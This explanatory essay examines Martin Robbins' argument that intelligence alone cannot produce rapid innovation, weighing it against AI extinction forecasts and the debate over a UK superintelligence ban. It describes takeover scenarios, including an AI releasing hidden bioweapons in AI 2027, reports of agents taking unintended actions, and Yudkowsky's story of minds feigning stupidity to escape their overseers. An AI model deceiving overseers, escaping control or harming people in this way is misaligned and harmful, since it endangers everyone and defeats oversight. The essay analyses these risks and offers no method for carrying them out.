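# Martin Robbins' "nerd's fallacy" argument against AI apocalypse scenarios

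## Robbins' essay and the forecasts it disputes

Most forecasts in which artificial intelligence (AI) destroys humanity assume that a machine far cleverer than people could quickly invent whatever it needed to overpower them. The British writer Martin Robbins calls this assumption the nerd's fallacy, because new technology requires not only intelligence but also real-world experiments and institutions able to act on the results.

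Robbins wrote about science and pseudoscience on the Guardian blog The Lay Scientist in the 2010s, and now writes a newsletter, The Value of Nothing, as M. F. Robbins. In his 20 September essay, *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026), he says he took up the subject because friends had begun to talk as though the end were near, and he wanted to find out whether the wider British public felt the same.

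### The events of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He gave his reasons on X, writing that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a further warning, that AI systems would soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". Of these claims, Robbins denies the one about revolutionising any field overnight.

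Coxon was a junior employee, and his post might have drawn less attention if a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, had not agreed with him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his reply, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. By the next day, Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

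The 10% estimate is one person's judgement. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* notes that Hubinger was not speaking for Anthropic and that he rates the risk from current models as low. He worries about a superintelligence that arises when AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. His estimate is therefore a guess about a chain of events that has not yet happened, and its credibility depends on the reasoning that links those events.

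In Britain the argument reached Parliament at once. The day before Coxon resigned, the minister for AI had already told MPs about a run of incidents over the summer. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, described AI agents that took consequential actions their operators had not intended, in cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had reported. Then, on the day of the resignation itself, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it, with help from a parliamentary lawyer, and in ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* the group presents it as a first step toward an international agreement. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

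Three days later ControlAI published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They wanted Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a treaty. Sobel says over 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's wider call for binding regulation.

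Robbins argues against this letter. He connects it with the earlier resignation of the Anthropic researcher Mrinank Sharma, who had declared the world in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one.

### From an intelligence explosion to extinction

The reasoning behind the letter dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term still used for any process in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that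 man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Good's machine is now called a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in the 1990s, in a phrase Robbins quotes, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and skill with people among those fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition describes only a mind and does not include a laboratory, factory or workforce.

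The length of the explosion matters because a slow one would give governments and companies time to notice and correct problems, while a rapid one might leave them only one attempt. Forecasters call a takeoff rapid when AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within weeks, months or at most a few years. Stephen Hawking described something similar when he said that AI would "redesign itself at an ever increasing rate", a remark that a member of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights read out to a witness.

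To get from Good's intelligence explosion to human extinction, a forecaster has to add at least three claims. The superintelligence must have aims that conflict with human survival, which is plausible if, as Hubinger says, nobody yet knows how to give it the right ones. It must have some reason to remove people, for instance because they might switch it off or because they occupy resources it could use. And it must have the means, which forecasters usually supply with new technology. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reproduces a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, in which an AI releases "a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities". The weapons infect almost everyone without symptoms until a chemical spray triggers them. Drones hunt down the survivors, and robots scan the brains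 of the dead.

Nobody has a pathogen like that, or robots that can copy a brain. The AI in the story has to develop, produce and deploy them before anyone can stop it. So the scenario requires the AI to become superintelligent quickly and then to turn its intelligence into working equipment quickly. A rapid takeoff, as defined above, covers only the first step. Robbins' objection applies mainly to the second, but also to the first, since AI research is itself a kind of technology development and needs experiments.

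The objection also applies to people who look forward to superintelligence, because if clever machines cannot create a plague overnight, they cannot create a cure for cancer overnight either. In an overview for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot notes that AI optimists and pessimists both expect an intelligence explosion but disagree about what comes after it.

The forecasts have become more urgent since Robbins wrote. On 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, and it now expects an AI that can do the work of a leading laboratory's researchers to arrive in 2027 if development continues on its present path. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who responded that there is "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will prevent people from going about life normally within a year. Shlegeris included war and other collateral damage as well as death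 or enslavement, so his figure is not an estimate of extinction and is not comparable to Hubinger's.

### Æthelred's pennies

Much of Robbins' essay is about politics. It opens in England in 1009, as the army of the Viking Thorkell the Tall approaches. King Æthelred had built a great fleet, but part of it broke away to go raiding and the rest was lost trying to stop it. The king then ordered three days of fasting, masses and barefoot walks to church, and his mints struck special pennies showing the lamb of God. Thorkell's men still burned Oxford. By 1014 Æthelred had fled to Normandy and Archbishop Wulfstan of York was preaching that the world was nearing its end. Robbins argues that the apocalypse was largely a concern of the elite, while ordinary people worried about armed men in their villages. Some of those men were Æthelred's. In 1002, the king's supporters had burned alive a group of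 Danes who had taken refuge in an Oxford church.

The lords, MPs and bishop who signed ControlAI's letter are the nobles of the modern version. Robbins looked for the same dread among the public and did not find it. Britons are gloomy about the country, but in official figures 64.4% of adults feel hopeful about their own future, and in the Ipsos Issues Index, where people name the country's problems without prompting, AI had not featured until now. He grants that surveys that first mention the dangers of AI do get a response. The two kinds of survey measure different things, since someone can think an AI disaster quite possible and still name the health service when asked what is wrong with Britain. Wennerberg offers Robbins some support. At a book talk by a left-wing critic of technology, he asked why activists on existential risk and opponents of data centres have so little to do with each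 other, and the audience laughed.

Robbins attributes the alarm to "rich American AI lobbyists" rather than voters. The backer he names, the billionaire Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is Estonian. Robbins also traces the policy to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the best-known recent book predicting extinction, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Nate Soares. In a 2023 article in *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Robbins asks why the signatories leave out the airstrikes. He thinks they should accept them if they truly believe extinction is at stake, and suggests that they may only be play-acting if they don't.

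That dilemma is weaker than it looks, because someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a treaty is achievable has good reason to try the treaty first and to fear a war between nuclear powers more than a data centre. People often sincerely believe in serious dangers without endorsing the most violent remedy available.

A more general reply to this side of the essay is that who holds a belief, and who pays to spread it, does not determine whether it is true. Rich men can fund campaigns about real dangers, and the public can be calm in the year before a disaster. Robbins' own example shows this, because Thorkell's army was real and Æthelred's court was right about the danger, though wrong about the remedy. By 1016 a Danish king ruled England.

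The political argument can reduce the weight given to testimony. Seventy signatures on one campaign's letter are weaker evidence than seventy people who each reached the same conclusion independently. A similar doubt applies to the laboratories' own staff. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, and Ball complains that the press assumed the people who make the technology must know best. Wennerberg, who is not a believer himself, presumes that the researchers mean what they say. They probably do, but their sincerity doesn't show whether an intelligence explosion would give a machine the means to kill everyone.

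### How far the bill would reach

Robbins quotes a passage from the bill that covers any resource one could reasonably expect to play a part in building superintelligence or to "materially assist" the work. He argues that under this wording, the chips in a phone, the graphics card in a games console or a container of rare books intended as training data could face controls like those on nuclear material. Offenders could go to prison for life.

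He links to a version prepared for the Ten Minute Rule, the procedure by which Sobel introduced the bill. The passage he quotes is not in the full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, whose clauses on resources are narrower. They require the home secretary to regulate only one resource, computing power, and they count only hardware "designed or configured primarily for the purpose of accelerating artificial intelligence workloads". A games console's graphics card falls outside that definition unless somebody sets it up mainly for AI work. The AI circuits in a recent phone might fall within it, but the phone's owner would have nothing to register, because only providers designated by the home secretary would have to keep records, starting with those that supply a significant share of the national total. Books and other training data are not on the list of regulated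 resources, but the home secretary could add them by regulation, which would stand unless Parliament voted it down.

Robbins is right about the life sentences, and the draft is also very broad in clause 14, which he does not mention. The clause makes it a crime to engage intentionally in "automated AI research and development", which covers AI systems that do a substantial part of the work of designing, training or testing other AI systems without a person approving each main stage. ControlAI has in effect tried to outlaw the first step of Good's intelligence explosion. The maximum penalty is the same as for building a superintelligence. An individual could be imprisoned for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes a late November letter in which the AI Security Institute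 told Burnham that companies "are now using AI to build their next models". Some of that work could well be criminal under the draft if a company did it in Britain.

Robbins also objects that "superintelligence" has "no operable meaning". The draft uses its own definition instead of Bostrom's. It counts an AI system as superintelligent if the system can seriously damage national security by neutralising, circumventing or rendering ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A court could perhaps apply that test to a finished system, but applying it to one that a company is still building would be much harder. This is presumably why ControlAI added a list of warning skills, such as hacking and large-scale manipulation, whose improvement would itself trigger controls.

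Robbins' remaining complaint is that nobody is developing superintelligence in Britain anyway, which is questionable because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Even if he is right, supporters of a ban can argue that it would help stop development elsewhere. A commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, proposes that Britain prohibit the technology at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere.

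The bill is unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely do, and the government declined to support this one. However, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were looking at narrower measures. Burnham took a firmer line before a committee of MPs on 30 November, saying that nations should rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

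### The lone inventor

Robbins was already questioning the idea of solitary genius in January 2016, when he wrote a Guardian essay, "Artificial intelligence: Gods, egos and Ex Machina", about Alex Garland's 2015 film. In the film Nathan, the founder of a search-engine company, builds a conscious robot at a remote estate with no staff except a servant, who turns out to be another of his machines. Discarded prototypes in the wardrobes show that he has had to experiment, but he has no colleagues and no close rivals. Robbins attacked this picture of a lone inventor who makes a new kind of mind more or less by being brilliant. The superintelligence in the extinction forecasts resembles Nathan in that it succeeds mostly through brilliance, with little mention of the suppliers, technicians and failed trials that inventors usually depend on.

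## The case that intelligence alone does not produce innovation

Robbins' argument implies that a superintelligence would need failed prototypes, just as Nathan did. It might design a new weapon or medicine in seconds, but somebody would still have to make it, test it and learn from the result.

### The argument step by step

The reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Inventing something new takes information that nobody yet has.
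2. People get that information by trying things in the world and seeing what happens.
3. Trials take time, materials and, often, somebody's permission.
4. Institutions such as companies, universities and regulators fund the trials, check them and pass on the results.
5. More intelligence therefore does not bring proportionally faster progress.

Robbins names the ingredients: real-world experiments, feedback and social institutions. The rest is a reconstruction, including the order of the steps, the reasons trials are slow and the word "proportionally".

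The plague in *AI 2027* illustrates the premises. Nobody has ever made such a germ, so an AI could not look up whether it would work. To find out, it would have to test the germ on living things and wait for each infection to run its course. It would also need equipment and staff, and it would have to hide the work from the people whose job is to prevent it. If the first version failed, as first versions usually do, it would have to work out why and start again.

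A small calculation shows why progress would lag behind intelligence. Suppose that a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of cognitive labour (choosing a target, designing molecules, interpreting data) and six years of waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond. A machine that does the thinking a thousand times faster cuts the four years to about a day and a half. The drug still takes six years, so the project as a whole goes only 1.7 times faster. In general, if thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and AI speeds it up by a factor *s*, the whole project speeds up by

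1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With *p* at 40% the ceiling is 1.7, and with *p* at 99% it is 100. A great deal therefore depends on *p*, which is close to 1 in pure mathematics and much lower in medicine.

The formula also holds the number of trials fixed. A cleverer researcher might need fewer, by choosing better ones or inferring more from old results, and then the six years would shrink too. The premises establish that some trials are necessary, but not how many.

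### From "not enough" to "no apocalypse"

Critics of the extinction forecasts draw three conclusions from premises like these, and the conclusions need very different amounts of support.

The most modest version of the argument is that intelligence is not sufficient for progress. Almost nobody denies this, and one example is enough to establish it. A mind in a sealed room with no instruments will never produce a vaccine.

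A bolder conclusion is that intelligence is usually not the bottleneck, meaning that some other input is scarcer and sets the pace. Establishing this takes evidence from each field on how long researchers spend thinking and how long they spend waiting, since a single example can't show what is usual. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) makes the case for medicine, where she expects regulation and clinical trials to set the pace. If AI makes thinking abundant, other inputs will become the bottleneck even in fields where thinking is the bottleneck today, though those fields may have a burst of progress first.

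The boldest conclusion is that there will be no rapid takeoff and therefore no apocalypse. This follows only if trials are slow in AI research itself, where most experiments run on computers and need no cells or patients. Trials must also be slow along every route by which an AI could do catastrophic harm, including routes that use weapons people already have. Finally, people must notice the danger during the delay and act on it.

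Showing that intelligence alone does not produce innovation does not support Robbins' case against AI apocalypse scenarios. A forest fire needs oxygen as well as fuel, but the oxygen is already there. An AI that needs laboratories, chips and employees may likewise find them already available for hire. The claim that such resources are the bottleneck gives his argument more support, but it holds only in most cases, and an AI intent on harm would look for the exceptions.

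The same gap appears in Good's intelligence explosion. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence, though he finds it plausible that each generation of models will be better than the last at building its successor. If superintelligence needs something more, it matters a great deal whether that takes decades to collect or only costs money.

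Delay also does not guarantee safety. A rapid takeoff can still take a few years, so experiments that take months would slow it without preventing it. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the "superintelligence perspective" into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Each prediction combines a claim about direction with one about speed and scale. Robbins' premises mostly concern speed, and they apply most strongly to the third prediction. They give no reason to think that AI will stop improving or that its makers will learn to control it.

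The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that people worried about AI safety should be arguing over an intelligence explosion at all. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he complains that almost every discussion he hears in San Francisco centres on it. If he is right, showing that no explosion will happen would settle less than either side thinks.

### Kelly's "thinkism"

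Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, called this idea "thinkism" in 2008, long before Robbins gave it his own name. Kelly's essay *Thinkism*, published on his blog The Technium, attacks the idea of the Singularity, a moment after which self-improving machines would push progress beyond anything people can now imagine. Kelly supposes that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known believers in the Singularity. He says "not much" would happen the next day.

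The believers he quotes expect much more. In their story, the AI takes over the internet's idle computers within hours, works out how artificial proteins fold a few hours later, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device, which can build more advanced ones. Every step works the first time. Kelly attributes this expectation to "a confusion between intelligence and work", and he quotes one believer who wrote that even humans could probably solve the problems if they had hundreds of years to think.

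Kelly replies that hundreds of years of thinking would not reveal how a cell ages, because nobody has made the necessary measurements yet. His main addition to the argument is that experiments on living things take calendar time, whoever designs them, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. His example from physics is less careful. He says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would know nothing new without a particle collider. Such physicists might get more out of the collisions already on record, or design a cheaper collider, though they would still need collisions to study.

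Kelly concedes that a very capable AI would speed up science and ask questions that no human would ask. He argues against instant discovery, which is roughly what Coxon predicted when he wrote of AI revolutionising any field overnight. Most forecasters allow more time. *AI 2027* gives its AI a few years to get from automated research to the plague. Kelly told his readers that they could relax, but he does not show that a few years would be too short.

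In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argues against the hope that computer simulation could replace experiments. A simulation runs faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, and researchers must check it against the real thing to learn whether the omission mattered. A simulation of a human body that included every molecule would run more slowly than the body. Kelly is right about complete simulations, but engineers seldom need one. Chip designers can test circuits in software before manufacture because they know which details they can safely ignore. Biologists often do not know this about a cell, so his argument is stronger for plagues and cures than for electronics.

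He also applies the objection to the intelligence explosion. He argues that inventing a better mind takes data, experiments and trial and error, so an AI cannot produce a cleverer successor just by thinking hard. That seems right, but experiments on artificial minds do not have to wait for cells to grow. In his August 2026 essay *Without a theory of intelligence*, Kelly expects AI to let scientists run "endless experiments on whole and partial minds", much as the microscope let them study germs. He hopes this will lead to a theory of intelligence, which he thinks nobody has yet. If such experiments are really so easy to run, thinkism may be less of a mistake in AI research than in any other field.

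Kelly never put the risk at zero. In 2017 he compared a superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, arguing that it deserves some precautions but should not govern science or city planning. Whether that is good advice depends entirely on the probability, since it would be reasonable for a one-in-a-million danger but very poor for Hubinger's 10%.

George Hotz, who blogs as geohot, has reached similar conclusions from manufacturing. His company, comma, makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026) responds to a forecast illustrated with a data centre in the ocean. Anyone can generate the picture, he writes, but whoever builds the data centre must deal with suppliers who send the wrong part, equipment that fails after 20 minutes, and barnacles. A boat from China takes three weeks, and a factory needs three months to make a chip. Customers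 can pay for air freight to shorten the shipping time, but they can't pay to have a chip made in a day.

Hotz once believed in a sudden takeoff, and he still thinks machines, or some hybrid, will probably succeed humanity eventually. So a person can accept everything Robbins says about experiments and supply chains and still not find the future reassuring.

Robbins is not the first to blame the mistake on a type of person. Kelly remarked that thinkism appeals to "a lot of guys who like to think", and The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* calls overrating raw intelligence "the classic egghead blunder". People who have succeeded by being clever may well exaggerate what cleverness can do. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

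### Knowledge that no single mind holds

Kelly wrote mostly about experiments, while Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, concentrated on the other things an inventor depends on. *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk he gave in Zagreb, published on Idle Words, draws on *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways. The castaways include a brilliant professor who can make a radio out of coconuts, but they never manage to build a boat. Cegłowski says Intel's greatest chip designers, stranded in the same way, would need centuries to start making microchips again. They depend on thousands of other people who know how to purify the silicon, grind the lenses and run the power station.

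Cegłowski's desert island example is a good one, but a superintelligence would probably begin in a data centre belonging to a company with suppliers, staff and a line of credit, and it could order what it needed as the company does now. The example does suggest that a machine would be foolish to destroy civilisation before it had some replacement for human workers. A catastrophe would then have to wait until the replacement was built, which would give people a chance to notice.

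Cegłowski also argues that people might have to babysit an AI for decades. He reasons that intelligent creatures learn by interacting with the world and each other, at a pace of seconds or longer, and that the young of more intelligent species take longer to grow up. Language models have since avoided much of this slow learning by training on what people have already written, so they absorb in months what people took centuries to learn. The argument applies more strongly to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing and seldom write down.

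Robbins' argument from brain surgery has held up less well. He says he cannot find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it and repeat the process until he is the best neurosurgeon in history, and he suspects that an AI would be just as tangled inside. But an AI can help design and train a successor, as human researchers do, instead of operating on itself. According to the AI Security Institute, companies already use AI this way.

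François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, developed the social side of the argument in his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence is always skill at particular problems in a particular environment. Most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in language, books, tools and other people, so he concluded that no brain could design a greater one by itself. Civilisation does improve its own abilities, since science produces instruments that make further science possible, but those abilities have not exploded. The number of scientists and their funding have grown enormously, but Chollet judged that their progress has stayed roughly steady, because each discovery tends to be harder than the last and larger groups are harder to coordinate. Mind Matters' *The "superintelligent AI myth"* (2018) largely agreed with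 him.

Chollet's case is the most ambitious of these, because he disputes the intelligence explosion itself as well as what might follow it. His argument relies on a contestable reading of history, since there is no agreed unit of scientific progress. He also claimed that extra intelligence stops helping beyond a certain point, so that an IQ of 170 brings no more achievement than one of 130. Evidence from the long-running Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth contradicts this. Even within the top 1% of ability, the American children who scored highest at about 13 went on to produce more patents and scientific publications. But the study compared people who all had access to the same laboratories and journals, so it supports Chollet's broader view that intelligence works through its surroundings.

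### Hanson's doubt about a single winner

Over a longer period, history looks much less steady than Chollet suggests. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on the blog Overcoming Bias. By Hanson's estimates, the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. If machine intelligence brought another jump of similar size, the economy might double every few weeks.

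Hanson did not think progress would be slow, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about where it would happen. Yudkowsky thought one AI, starting in one laboratory, could improve itself until it overpowered everyone else. Hanson thought improvement comes mostly from many small innovations made in different places. Firms copy, buy and sell these innovations, and a firm that tried to develop everything alone would fall behind firms that traded. A lone AI in a basement would have the same disadvantage.

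His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. This was about as close to deliberate self-improvement as anyone had come. Engelbart's team produced the mouse and early versions of hypertext and on-screen windows, but the rest of the industry adopted these inventions and overtook the laboratory. One case cannot prove much, particularly because people still did the thinking in Engelbart's laboratory, and the forecasts are about machines that do it themselves.

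Hanson also argues that superintelligence cannot explain why an AI's owners failed to notice and stop its early growth, because the AI becomes superintelligent only after it has pulled ahead of its rivals. In response, *contra hanson on ai risk* argues that the owners may not notice because developers cannot tell what a model will be able to do before they train it, or even for some time afterwards. This weakens Hanson's objection, since a dangerous model need not be clever enough to hide if nobody has yet found the right way to test it. But the reply explains only how a laboratory could overlook a jump in ability, and does not address Hanson's doubts that any jump would be large enough to put one AI ahead of the whole world.

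Hanson supports Robbins' premise that innovation is a social process, but he denies that this makes it slow. An economy that doubles every few weeks could produce many new weapons in a year, even if no single machine controlled them.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In a related objection, Robbins complains that superintelligence has "no operable meaning." If intelligence is not a single quantity in the way height is, then nobody can have vastly more of it, and it is unclear what would make each machine in Good's series more intelligent than the last.

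Kelly gives the fullest version of this argument. He infers that minds differ in many separate ways, and that any design has to trade some abilities against others, because nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. People instead imagine a ladder, he writes, with a mouse near the bottom, a genius near the top and superintelligence on some rung above. Idle Words raises a related possibility, that human-level intelligence is such a compromise and that anything much cleverer might be crippled by despair.

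Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, updates the objection by arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence, whatever it turns out to be, comes in amounts. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who explained the new intelligence tests to the public in 1923 with the sentence "Intelligence is what the tests test." The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected 70-odd definitions from experts, no two of which quite agreed. Brock does not offer a definition of his own.

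A forecaster can accept nearly all of this and still define superintelligence by what a system achieves. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Similarly, one test in ControlAI's draft bill is whether a system could neutralise the army or the police. Neither definition requires a single scale. A machine could outscore the best human at each of a thousand tasks without anyone combining the scores. It would not need to beat a squirrel at finding acorns, because nobody's safety depends on that.

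Kelly's point about trade-offs is a better reply, because it implies that no single machine will ever be ahead in every ability. He observes that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This comparison gives his argument little support, because machines as a class were enough to transform the world. A general AI system can also call on specialised programs, just as a grandmaster can consult a chess computer. Good's intelligence explosion requires only that machines start out better than people at designing AI, an ability that people can test.

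Kelly then asks what evidence shows that humans aren't the limit of intelligence. Bensinger and colleagues answer with the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Human ability was plainly not the limit in Go. But Go also suits Robbins' argument well, because the program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against itself, and each game quickly gave it a definite result. It had plenty of feedback as well as a good method of learning from it. Vaccines and weapons have no fixed set of rules that would let a computer test them as quickly.

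Defining superintelligence by achievement gives the word a clear meaning but makes the forecast harder to support. An AI that passed every written examination but could not get a new device to work in a factory would not be a superintelligence by Bensinger and colleagues' definition. Forecasters who adopt this definition cannot infer mastery of every practical field from better coding or mathematics scores alone. They also have to explain how the machine would acquire practical abilities and how many experiments it would need to do so.

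## The case that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agree that a superintelligence would have to run some experiments. They expect it to need far fewer than people do, because a better scientist chooses more revealing experiments and learns more from each. On this view, the number of trials a new medicine or weapon requires depends on who designs the trials.

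### The shopping trip

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car would shorten the ride but not the hour in the shop, so Yudkowsky and Soares accept the limit that Amdahl's law describes.

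However, they think a clever shopper could shorten the hour in the shop too. To allow for this, keep *p* and *s* as before and let *r* be the factor by which better thinking cuts the time spent on trials. The project then speeds up by

1 / (*p*/*s* + (1 − *p*)/*r*).

If the thinking became almost instantaneous for the ten-year drug with six years of trials, an *r* of 1 would make the project 1.7 times faster, as before. If *r* were 10, the drug would take about seven months, and if *r* were 100, about three weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares do not estimate *r*, but they give several reasons to expect it to be large.

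A better reasoner can sometimes find the answer in old observations, or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. Failing that, an AI could run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several questions in one complicated experiment and untangle the results afterwards, which makes sense if the extra thinking is easy for it. It could also invent faster equipment. Instead of ordering a series of drugs from a laboratory, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make them all. Or it could take its ten best guesses about how something works and, without testing any of them, build a device that functions whichever is right.

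Human scientists already use most of these methods, so the methods must work to some extent. Statisticians have combined several questions in one field trial since the 1920s, and engineers built an early GPS satellite that could keep time with or without Einstein's correction. But each method has a limit. Averaging many unreliable tests reduces random error but not any error the tests share. If a drug works in mice but fails in people, testing it on ten thousand mice instead of ten won't reveal the problem. Somebody would have to invent the bacterium and get it working. And preparing for ten possibilities helps only if one of them is true, which is least certain in the fields that scientists understand worst.

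*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also points to the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, because better methods and machines let researchers map most of the genome in the final two years. People do work on the bottlenecks they notice, and a faster mind would have more time to do so. Still, the project took 13 years, and its engineers had to develop the better machines by trial and error.

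Bensinger and colleagues also support the argument by comparing software with space probes. Programmers try things constantly because they lose nothing when an attempt fails. Probe designers get one launch, so they plan for years, run cheap simulations and pack in as many instruments as they can. Bensinger and colleagues infer that a very fast mind, to which every test seems slow, "can afford to treat everything like a space probe". They add that such a mind would favour very small machines or engineered microbes, because trials of these run faster than trials of anything on a human scale. This is a good point against Robbins, since a superintelligence with a choice of technologies need not pick one that takes six years to test.

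Space probes often work the first time, in places nobody has visited, which is evidence that thought can replace trials. However, engineers shake, freeze and bake the parts on the ground first, and they rely on laws of motion that astronomers have checked for centuries. Even so, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team used metric units and another did not. A superintelligence would presumably not make that mistake, but it would have a harder time predicting how a living cell behaves, because nobody has equations for cells as reliable as those for orbits.

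### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky made his boldest claim about how much thought can infer from a little data long before the book, in the short story *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes seem to form a message in bits (ones and zeros). Within hours people notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 and that the message roughly repeats after every 512 groups, as the rows of a picture would. The stars stop after about six weeks, having sent 4,194,304 bits in a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows.

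After years of studying the grid, the world's scientists are left with two theories. One is that the grid is a flat image of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other is that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step according to fixed rules. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show brilliant students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' theories predict the rest.

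Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits already show that it looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted, but that it fits small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space. A third grid, after another decade, shows how the movements change speed, and the scientists have to make major revisions to the new physics. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as they expect.

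Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. In the story's best-known claim, he says that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would have general relativity "under direct consideration". He adds that it might even guess general relativity from a single frame that also showed how a blade of grass bends.

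He grants that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it. On average, one bit can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. A theory that starts with a probability of one in 2ⁿ therefore needs roughly *n* bits of evidence to become a plausible candidate. If general relativity took a thousand bits to write down, and a reasoner based each theory's starting probability on its length, about a thousand bits of evidence could be enough to make it plausible, and one webcam frame can hold millions.

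This way of counting comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and favours the simpler ones. No real machine can carry it out because it needs infinite computing power. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that the limit is too far beyond anything people have achieved to be reassuring.

The people in the story stand for an AI and the aliens for us. By the end, the people have worked out that their universe is probably a simulation on the aliens' computer and that the aliens are not very bright. They pretend to be stupid too. They talk their way onto the aliens' internet, read the aliens' physics papers, solve the aliens' version of protein folding and pay a dupe to mix some vials that come in the post. The contents assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build better ones. This takes three days for the aliens but half a billion years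 for the people.

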